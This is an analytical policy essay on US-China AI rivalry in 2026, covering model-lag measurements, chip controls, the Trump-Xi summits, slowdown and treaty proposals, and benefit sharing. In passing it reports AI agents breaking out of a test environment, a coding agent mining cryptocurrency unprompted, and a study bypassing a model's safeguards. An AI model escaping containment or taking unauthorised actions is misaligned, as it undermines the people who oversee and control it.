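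The shutdown did not last. White House adviser David Sacks said he hoped Fable 5 would return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. But an administration official said any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

The June directive showed how fast a leading power can withdraw rented access to AI. A British member of parliament said hospitals and companies in his country were using Fable 5 when they lost access to it. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on American access would have noticed that Washington had cut off its allies without warning, over a problem that had little to do with them.

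### What "Before parity" proposes

*Before parity* looks ahead to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for May. It advises the United States neither to rush to exploit its lead nor to cooperate too soon. It proposes a "defensive catch-up period", presumably like Project Glasswing, when a new model crosses an agreed threshold above the state of the art, so that defenders could repair their systems first. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model moved ahead of the American ones. Washington would also restate its red lines against attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise not to carry out any itself.

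The essay predicts that the United States will tighten its controls on chip exports, which China would resent. It suggests that Anthropic could scan the code of an agreed list of important Chinese firms for flaws in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's own engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much they could use the model.

The laggard keeps what it receives from the scanning, which is a great advantage over most of what a leader can offer. Once a Chinese bank has repaired a flaw, no later American government can undo the repair. Scanning also lets the United States protect a rival without giving it the means to attack, much as Kennedy's officials did with weapon locks.

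The trouble is that the Chinese firms would have to show their code to American engineers, who would learn about each flaw before the firms could repair it. The firms could not tell whether the engineers had reported everything, or whether American intelligence agencies had seen the list of flaws. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to dislike Baruch's survey of its uranium. China could insist on running the scans on computers it controlled, but then Anthropic would have to worry about theft of the model.

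China would have given up nothing by signing its side of the catch-up pledge, since the pledge would bind it only after it had taken the lead. It would then face the same temptation that makes American promises hard to believe now.

A Chinese company soon showed some restraint without any agreement. On 14 August the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also held back the model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run once they are released, for two weeks while it finished safety tests. A Beijing-based researcher told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

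Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software, and releasing the weights ended any chance of restricting the model later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A pledge to observe a catch-up period would therefore have to state how long the period lasts and whether the developer may publish the weights afterwards, neither of which *Before parity* settles.

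### Whether serious talks have to wait

The essay's most important claim is that a credible conversation about governance and control will be impossible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It bases this on nuclear history, comparing China to the Soviet Union.

Some of that history fits, since Moscow put off talks on limiting missiles until it had nearly caught up. But it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency while it was still well behind. And waiting until both sides had multiple-warhead missiles left both sides' silos vulnerable.

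*Before parity* also contains evidence against its own claim. It praises the Biden-era commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons, and China agreed to that commitment while behind in AI. It also warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more incentive it has to sabotage American projects, which makes the period before parity the most dangerous time to have no agreement.

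The claim seems about right for permanent limits on what a state may build, but wrong for narrower bargains about conduct, release and defence. China plainly wanted something in Singapore, and it would have had less reason to want it after September, when it could scan its own banks with a Chinese model.

"Comparable capabilities" is also hard to define. If it means the level of Mythos Preview, China reached it within about five months, at least in hacking. If it means the level of the best American model at any given time, China may never reach it, even if it keeps catching up with earlier American models.

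### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the lead in months begin with a Chinese model and look for the date when American models were equally good. CAISI does this by giving each model a capability score, θ, and each test question a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model answers correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose capability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests in hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. It then converts them to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

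DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by May 2026, scored 800, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task the Chinese model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

| Chinese model | Ability tested | About level with | Lag | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
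| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months | AISI |

The hacking results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a gap of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. AISI has fewer simulated attacks than separate tasks, so it considers the attacks weaker evidence.

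The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind on the tests the company chose to report. But it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5, on a set of software problems that CAISI wrote itself and never published. Developers can train a model for well-known tests, even unintentionally, so the unpublished ones deserve more weight.

Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages do not convert into months, and they shrink automatically on tests where every good model scores close to 100%. In CAISI's results, for example,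 DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

The trend may also reverse. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

The evidence points to an American lead of roughly four to eight months in December 2026, shorter in hacking than overall. The true lead may be somewhat longer because the measurements use release dates. Axios observes that some American laboratories have slowed their releases over security risks while Chinese ones press ahead, so China may have caught up less than the measurements suggest.

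### The forecast about Mythos

As late as July, China looked some way from matching Mythos. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Kimi K3 never built an exploit that would let an attacker run any program on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

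GLM-5.3 appeared four weeks later. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on the same test of exploit building, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because different testers set up the test differently. On 29 September, however, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in warning about unguarded Chinese models, but it also had a commercial reason not to say that one had caught up with its own.

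The forecast therefore came true slightly early. The announcement came four months after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic confirmed the result a week before the six-month mark. Abdullahi (2026) uses "nears" rather than "matches" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, which is fair. But the forecast concerned only Mythos Preview. By August the newer Mythos 5 was scoring 78.0% on exploit building, so the United States still had a clear lead at the frontier.

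### The dispute over distillation

Kyle Chan, a researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, testified in April 2026 at a congressional hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), addresses the view of some Americans that Chinese laboratories keep up mainly by distillation. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. He accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, run through networks of accounts that disguised who was behind them. Chinese laboratories have also used smuggled chips and rented computers abroad.

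GLM-5.3 offers some support for Chan's view. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, so Z.ai would have had great difficulty collecting its outputs in bulk, yet GLM-5.3 came close to matching its hacking ability within months. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking in controlled environments. Z.ai could still have distilled other American models, which were on public sale throughout.

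If Chinese progress depends mostly on distillation, the United States can lengthen its lead by guarding its models better, and it needs a deal less. In that case, a Chinese promise to stop distilling would also be worth concessions. If Chan is right, better guarding might add only a few months to the lead, and American officials who expected more would overestimate how long they could wait before making a deal. CIA analysts made a similar mistake in the 1940s when they relied on control of uranium to delay the Soviet bomb.

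### Months of lead in models, years in chips

The American lead in compute is larger and will probably last longer. According to Chan's testimony, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times as much, and the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The gap in computing power is probably wider than the gap in spending between comparable firms, because individual Chinese chips perform much worse than Nvidia's best.

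China's main difficulty is making advanced chips in quantity. Its factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older equipment, which wastes many chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Chinese firms still hope to raise output of advanced wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years.

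A six-month lead in models gives the leader little to bargain with, because whatever it offers loses most of its value in less time than governments usually need to negotiate, and the laggard can simply wait. If Trump had offered at a summit in May to scan Chinese code, the work would have had to begin within about three months to be of much use. But a short lead does make promises of brief restraint believable, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model for a few months while others repair their software.

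The American lead in chips is a stronger position than the lead in models, because China cannot quickly copy chip factories and would need years to catch up. Chips also suit a staged transfer, since the United States can count them, deliver them in batches and stop if China breaks its word. Compute lets the leader regain ground after a pause, so China may need longer to catch up than the lag between models suggests. A country with more chips can also run more copies of an equally good model, so China did not gain equal hacking power when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.

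But chips are also harder for the leader to give up, because they change the balance of power and Washington cannot recall them after delivery. Yet Chan finds that export controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run and pushed Beijing into a national effort to do without American chips, so the offer loses value each year that Washington withholds it.

The two leads therefore give the governments different reasons to delay. China can expect to match today's American models by next summer, and the United States can expect to have far more compute for years. The most natural trade would be some American chips for Chinese restraint in releasing dangerous models. *Before parity* instead pairs tighter chip controls with code scanning, so China would have to accept a loss lasting years in return for help it would need for only a few months.

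American policy in June was not designed for such a trade. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained that the same government favoured exporting advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models, according to Kahn. If that was the policy, Washington was selling its more durable advantage, in chips, for money while guarding a lead in models that would soon disappear.

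## The American-Chinese talks of 2026 and proposals to slow down together

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments had held no official talks on AI since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. After the three meetings, the two countries had a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on what either could build.

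| Meeting | What either government put in writing about AI | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing in the American list of outcomes | The two countries would restart AI talks |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | They might also discuss avoiding "bifurcation of our two systems" |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, in the Chinese account | Humans would take part in military decisions, and there would be "minimum guardrails" |

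### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In May the two leaders agreed to restart the AI talks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. American officials hoped for at least one round of AI talks before Xi came to Washington. Above all, they wanted a joint working group of officials who understood the technology and had the authority to negotiate.

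After many delays, the two sides added AI to trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government listed the working group among the results it published that month.

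Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are almost the same except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". SI is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use that name, but Beijing kept "AI" in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

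The difference in names would matter if the two governments ever negotiated limits, because a ban on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or only systems that nobody has built yet.

It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That same month OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had broken out of a test environment, and a Chinese internet regulator responded by warning of "extreme loss of control", as ChinaTechNews reports. The agreed wording would not clearly oblige Washington to report such a case to Beijing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working arrangements could help keep disputes from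 escalating.

The only part with a date was the next round of the dialogue, due in November. It is unclear whether that round took place as planned.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

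The first version would cover a ship's defensive gun that chooses its own targets, while the second would cover only the decision to begin something large. No government wants to leave that decision to a machine anyway, so a government that promised not to would give up almost nothing. Neither government put either version in writing. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), attributes the line about keeping AI under human control to Xi alone and does not apply it to the military. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

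Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

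Trump's warmest assurance to Xi was that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A Chinese official could take that as a warning that the assurance might not last, because Trump's party had just done badly in the midterm elections and his term ends in January 2029.

### The chip rule of 16 November

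On the day Trump left for Asia, his Commerce Department restricted China's access to American chips in other countries. Chinese companies cannot buy the best American AI chips, but they had been renting time on them in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Sellers also need more licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.

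Rented computing power would have suited a bargain well because Washington can end a rental quickly. Washington could have offered China access month by month in exchange for restraint, and stopped if China broke the agreement. Instead, it cut off access without asking for anything.

The restriction could still be traded away later, perhaps when the two leaders meet again in Miami in mid-December, but Bessent did not present it as a bargaining chip. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

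### Why China has been slow to negotiate

China has long resisted bilateral talks with the United States in fields where it believes it is behind, according to ChinaTechNews. The Soviet Union behaved similarly over missiles in the 1960s.

Soviet history may be another reason for reluctance. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May opinion column in Townhall, recounts an exchange between the columnist and a counterpart in Beijing. The columnist said that Washington and Moscow had spent more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis working toward coordination on nuclear weapons, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply is doubtful as history, because the Soviet Union had much bigger problems than arms control, and it is a single remark by an unnamed person. But it suggests that citing nuclear treaties as a model, as Americans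 often do, may put Chinese listeners off.

Beijing also suspects that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. In September, Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that both sides of the American debate over slowing down shared the aim of containing China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). State media have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they could also cite American politicians in support of it. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just argued that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

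For years China often asked the United States to ease its chip export controls as a condition for talking about AI. Washington saw this as a very large concession, since it would be giving China lasting computing power in exchange for a conversation. The request makes more sense from the Chinese side because, in Powell's terms, chips are an immediate transfer, so a laggard that receives them does not have to believe any promise about the future.

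The demand may be fading. An adviser to the Chinese government told ChinaTechNews' source that Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. Consistent with this, Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build up its own supply. He also said China was probably many years behind, though an official defending export controls would be expected to say so.

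If the adviser is right, the United States withheld its most valuable offer until China began to lose interest in it. The United States now has less to offer, though China may be more willing to negotiate.

Chinese leaders also have more reason to worry about the technology itself. In 2025 Alibaba revealed that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. In March 2026 the government banned state workers from using a popular AI agent after warnings that it leaked data. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement. Whether it is ahead or behind in AI, a government that fears these risks has a reason to negotiate.

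On 23 October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This was more than Beijing used to offer, but it risked little, because Trump was unlikely to accept global rules and Beijing could look responsible if he refused them. Washington could not learn much from the offer until Wang named a limit that China itself would accept.

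Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He expected each country to take some safety steps on its own and perhaps share more information, but he thought the joint working group was unlikely. "It might also need some accident or crisis," he said. The summit did not produce the working group.

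The talks also face practical obstacles. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so American officials are unsure whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, the kind of body it uses to make decisions across agencies. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 talks, complains that China's scripted diplomacy does not suit a subject that changes so fast. Those talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted to discuss AI more broadly.

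China wants more unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials, which participants say prepare the way for formal talks. American officials are wary and allege that China sends spies to the meetings. Officials who distrust each other this much over informal meetings seem unlikely to agree on inspections, but their distrust is also a reason to start with something small.

### Amodei's call to slow down

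On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). They wanted the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. The firms had a commitment problem of their own, because a company that slows alone loses customers to the others. Washington could solve this problem for American firms but not for Chinese ones.

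OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a deal with China would be easy, telling Fortune magazine that it would be "like a one-page document" and that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize for it. One page would be enough to state that neither country wants to lose control of AI, but not to settle who stops first or what each side may inspect, the issues over which the Baruch Plan failed.

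Trump rejected the idea. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins".

Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal a ploy to delay China's AI development. They had grounds to say so, because he also wanted Washington to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on distillation, chip smuggling and rented data centres. China already has only about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in ChinaTechNews, and these measures would reduce that fraction further.

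An American can see the two halves of this programme as consistent, since a longer lead lets the leader safely slow down for longer. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024. To a Chinese reader, the leader was asking everyone to slow down while taking away the laggard's means of catching up.

American companies would have slowed down immediately, which is better than promising to do so later. But China could have seen only that they were releasing models less often, not whether they had slowed the underlying research. Nobody with the authority to bind the United States had made China an offer.

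### Who stays ahead in a slowdown

Whether a slowdown keeps China in second place depends on how the limit works. Suppose, for simplicity, that China is six months behind and both countries now progress equally fast.

| Rule | What happens to the Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Both countries halve their pace | China needs twelve months to reach today's American level, and never catches up |
| Both stop at once | China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts |
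| Both may advance to an agreed level and then stop | The United States arrives first and waits, and China draws level six months later |

A rule about pace therefore preserves the lead, and doubles it when measured in time. An immediate halt also preserves it. Only the third rule, a ceiling somewhat above the best current models, lets the laggard catch up, and it does not require the leader to hand over any technology.

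A ceiling would eventually end the United States' lead. American companies would reach the permitted level first and have about six months to profit from it. The American promise to stop there would be hardest to believe just when it began to matter, because the United States would have the chips and experience to go further while China was still catching up. China would need a way to detect a breach quickly and a way to respond.

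The two countries do not progress equally fast, and a ceiling on ability needs a measure that both sides accept. Measurements of the current gap already differ by months depending on the tests used.

### Trading restrictions for restraint

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in the national security law outlet Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Throttling presumably means cutting off more of what China needs to build advanced AI, above all chips. The article's subtitle is "Trade Throttling for Pacing", so the United States would give up the restrictions in return for a Chinese slowdown.

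The first step of the argument is persuasive. The first two rules in the table would keep China behind for as long as the deal lasted, and China has refused to discuss much weaker arrangements while behind.

The second step of the argument, that China's refusal to accept second place makes a threat necessary, is less obvious. Offering China equality may not be enough, because a laggard that expects to catch up anyway has little reason to slow down in exchange. A threat to its chip supply makes continuing to race less attractive. In the earlier worked example, a laggard that could gain less by acting alone accepted an offer it would otherwise have refused.

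A threat of this kind works only with a promise attached. China has to believe that racing will bring the restrictions and that slowing down will prevent them. The promise is in doubt because the United States has been tightening its controls for years without offering China a way to avoid them. The rule of 16 November came six weeks after the article appeared and carried out part of the threat before anyone had proposed the deal. A restriction already in force can no longer be used as a threat to get China to sign. Washington could still offer to lift it, but China would again have to decide whether to trust an American promise.

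China can also retaliate. It supplies most of the world's rare earths, which many industries need, and in May the White House was pleased to have secured Chinese help with shortages. In September China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States penalised Chinese laboratories for distillation. More seriously, a throttle that really would keep China in second place gives Beijing the motive that Fearon and Powell describe, to act while it still can.

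If the two governments made the exchange, the United States would lift some of its restrictions and slow down somewhat itself, step by step as China slowed. The exchange would share one merit of McCloy's 1970 standstill, since both sides would move together and either could go back. China would not have to take much on trust because it could count the chips as they arrived. The United States would have the harder job of confirming that China was not using them to train forbidden models.

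The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a more modest proposal. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz published it on 10 September, two days before Amodei's call, and wrote it for the dialogue expected that month. They suggest that the two governments begin by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research. This might make it possible to keep AI under human control while the countries go on competing.

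Under this proposal, the United States would give up very little, and would do so immediately. China would not have to trust a promise, because it could judge the research when it received it, as Soviet engineers could judge the idea of a weapon lock. The proposal also has the same weakness as that case, because China would have no reason to slow down in return. It is best seen as a test of whether a pacing agreement is possible, and the September summit produced a forum where officials could try it.

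### A treaty that gives up the lead

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI had published a far more drastic plan, a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop all work that advances general AI until that work could continue safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

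The main limits apply to training, the process that produces a new model. They count the arithmetic operations a developer uses:

- Training that uses more than 10²² operations would need monitoring.
- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored data centres.

The ceiling is about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. The limit on chips is meant to make secret training slow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers usually get about 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, although they could reach the lower threshold in under three weeks. Better methods could achieve more with fewer operations, so the treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the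 agreement harder to check.

A council of member governments would oversee the system, giving China a formal say over the limits on American AI. This power sharing would be a much larger concession than anything Washington discussed with Beijing in 2026.

The United States would also lose the use of its greatest advantage, its far larger supply of chips, because under the treaty neither country could use chips to make more capable general models. American models would still be some months ahead of Chinese ones when the halt began, and would stay ahead, but the gap would no longer grow or lead to a decisive advantage. China would have to accept being slightly behind, and in exchange it would no longer risk being left far behind.

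Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this now, but they discuss how an agreement could be reached in stages as political support grows. The order of the stages would matter a great deal, as it did with the Baruch Plan. If the first stage were a count of every country's chips, China would have to reveal where its data centres are and which chips its companies had smuggled before the United States had stopped any training. Washington could then use the list to tighten its export controls and abandon the treaty. It would be fairer if both countries stopped their largest training runs during the count, though each would at first have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to check that the other had stopped.

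The more serious problem would come after the treaty was working, because the chips would still exist, most of them in the United States. If the agreement collapsed and each country used all its chips, a training run that took the Americans one month would take the Chinese seven. The 1970 American draft on multiple warheads had a similar flaw, since the United States could have stored warheads for later use. Inspectors could warn China that American data centres had resumed forbidden work, but China would still have fewer chips. Destroying some of the American chips, or moving them somewhere China could disable them, would reduce the problem at great expense.

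China would have more reason to trust the treaty if American leaders feared superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do. A government that believes the technology would kill its own citizens has no wish to cheat, however many chips it owns. But in September Trump talked about winning, and Beijing would need to see American behaviour change, at some cost to American companies, before it believed that Washington shared that fear.

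## Offering rivals a share of AI's benefits or of control over it

Besides lifting chip restrictions or pausing American training runs, the United States could give China money, models, chips or a say in how American companies develop AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington might use such offers in bargaining, sorts them into benefit sharing and power sharing, depending on how much they shift the balance of power. The two categories overlap, because a very large payment that the giver can never recover can also buy power.

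The essay argues that benefits alone may not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. If China stopped and Washington then broke the deal, the United States would have sole control of the technology, and China would have "little to show for its costly commitment." Fearing this, China might prefer to attack American data centres before the United States pulled too far ahead. A share of power would give China some protection, because China could use it to respond if Washington broke its word.

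This argument is strongest for a permanent halt. In a pause of a few months, China would keep its engineers and chips, so it could accept benefits in exchange without risking much. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly suggests that China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated.

### What the United States could hand over

A rival can most easily rely on an offer if the leader cannot take it back and the rival can see that the leader has delivered it. The table compares the main offers on both counts and on how much each would strengthen China.

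| Offer | Can the leader take it back? | Can the rival see delivery? | Does it strengthen the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments | Yes | Little, unless the sum is huge |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, within hours | Yes, but not whether better models exist | Somewhat, while access lasts |
| Model weights | No | Yes, by running the model | Yes |
| Chips | Not after delivery | Yes, by counting and testing them | Yes, greatly |
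| Defensive tools | It can withdraw tools it hosts, but repairs last | Partly, since it may not learn of every flaw | Mainly in defence |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes, by freezing them | Yes | Little, unless they carry control |
| Votes over development | Yes, by ignoring them | Only with a view inside the laboratories | Yes, while the leader obeys |

China could trust an offer of weights or chips more easily than any other, but these would also be the hardest offers for Washington to make. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic cites an analysis putting Chinese chipmaker Huawei's computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so it had a reason to choose a striking estimate. But even if the true figures were several times higher, a moderate shipment from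 Nvidia would add a great deal to China's supply.

Access to a hosted model is much safer for the United States. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to make it safer still. An American company could offer a model built for one purpose, such as healthcare, or a general model one to three generations old. It could filter the answers, monitor the users, or limit how fast the model runs. But each precaution makes the offer less attractive. Even a model one generation old is of little use to a country whose own models are only four to eight months behind, unless American companies begin keeping their best models secret.

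Shares in American AI companies would give China a reason not to sabotage them, since it would lose money if they failed. But Washington could freeze the shares in a crisis, as Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. China would then lose its stake just when the stake was supposed to discourage conflict.

Giving China a vote on whether an American company may train its next model is the clearest example of power sharing. The vote would be worth little if the United States could secretly ignore it. The essay also suggests lesser roles, such as helping to choose the tests for new models or receiving regular reports on American progress. These roles could help China judge whether the United States was keeping its other promises, though they would not let China block anything.

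Defensive tools, such as the code scanning proposed in *Before parity*, are the best compromise in the table, but they are not valuable enough to win a large concession. China might delay releasing a dangerous model in return for them, but it would hardly end its frontier programme.

### Coalitions that offer allies a share first

Several proposals for sharing AI start with America's friends and leave China until later. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a group of states built around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make three commitments:

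- They would hold their own companies' frontier models to common safety standards.
- They would share AI's benefits, especially with poorer members.
- They would keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, away from states outside the group.

The benefits would compensate members for accepting regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. The name refers to Atoms for Peace.

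The standards would apply only to models with dangerous capabilities. An international organisation would issue them, national governments would enforce them, and inspectors and fellow members would check the results. A state that violated the standards could lose its membership and with it access to advanced chips and software. This threat is serious for most countries because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

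O'Keefe wants the recipients to decide what kind of help they need, which might be cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash. He warns that a state could leave the group and keep any chips or weights it had received. The group therefore has reason to prefer benefits it can cut off, but the recipients have reason to prefer benefits they can keep.

*Chips for Peace* leaves open whether China could join. O'Keefe accepts that if China managed to build an independent chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened without China as a member. That gives China a reason to build the industry first and discuss membership afterwards.

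Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a more competitive plan, which he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for support in promoting democracy. Eventually, its isolated adversaries would do best to accept the same bargain, giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe.

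China would therefore get an offer, but only when the coalition was at its strongest and had least need to keep its word. If China had no better alternative, it might accept anyway. But China can read the plan now, while it can still compete, and the plan gives it good reason to race, steal or sabotage before the offer arrives. *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by the physicist Max Tegmark, adds that "scaling quickly" simply means racing to build AGI.

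The offer also threatens the Chinese government at home. Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to spread information that autocracies cannot block, and that dissidents will use it to undermine repressive rulers. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes this as using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, then turning the same technology against them. Few Chinese leaders would risk losing power in exchange for better medicine and faster growth.

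Amodei had not become more welcoming to China when he returned to the subject in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he is sceptical about most kinds of international cooperation on AI, although he thinks even dictatorships might cooperate against biological weapons.

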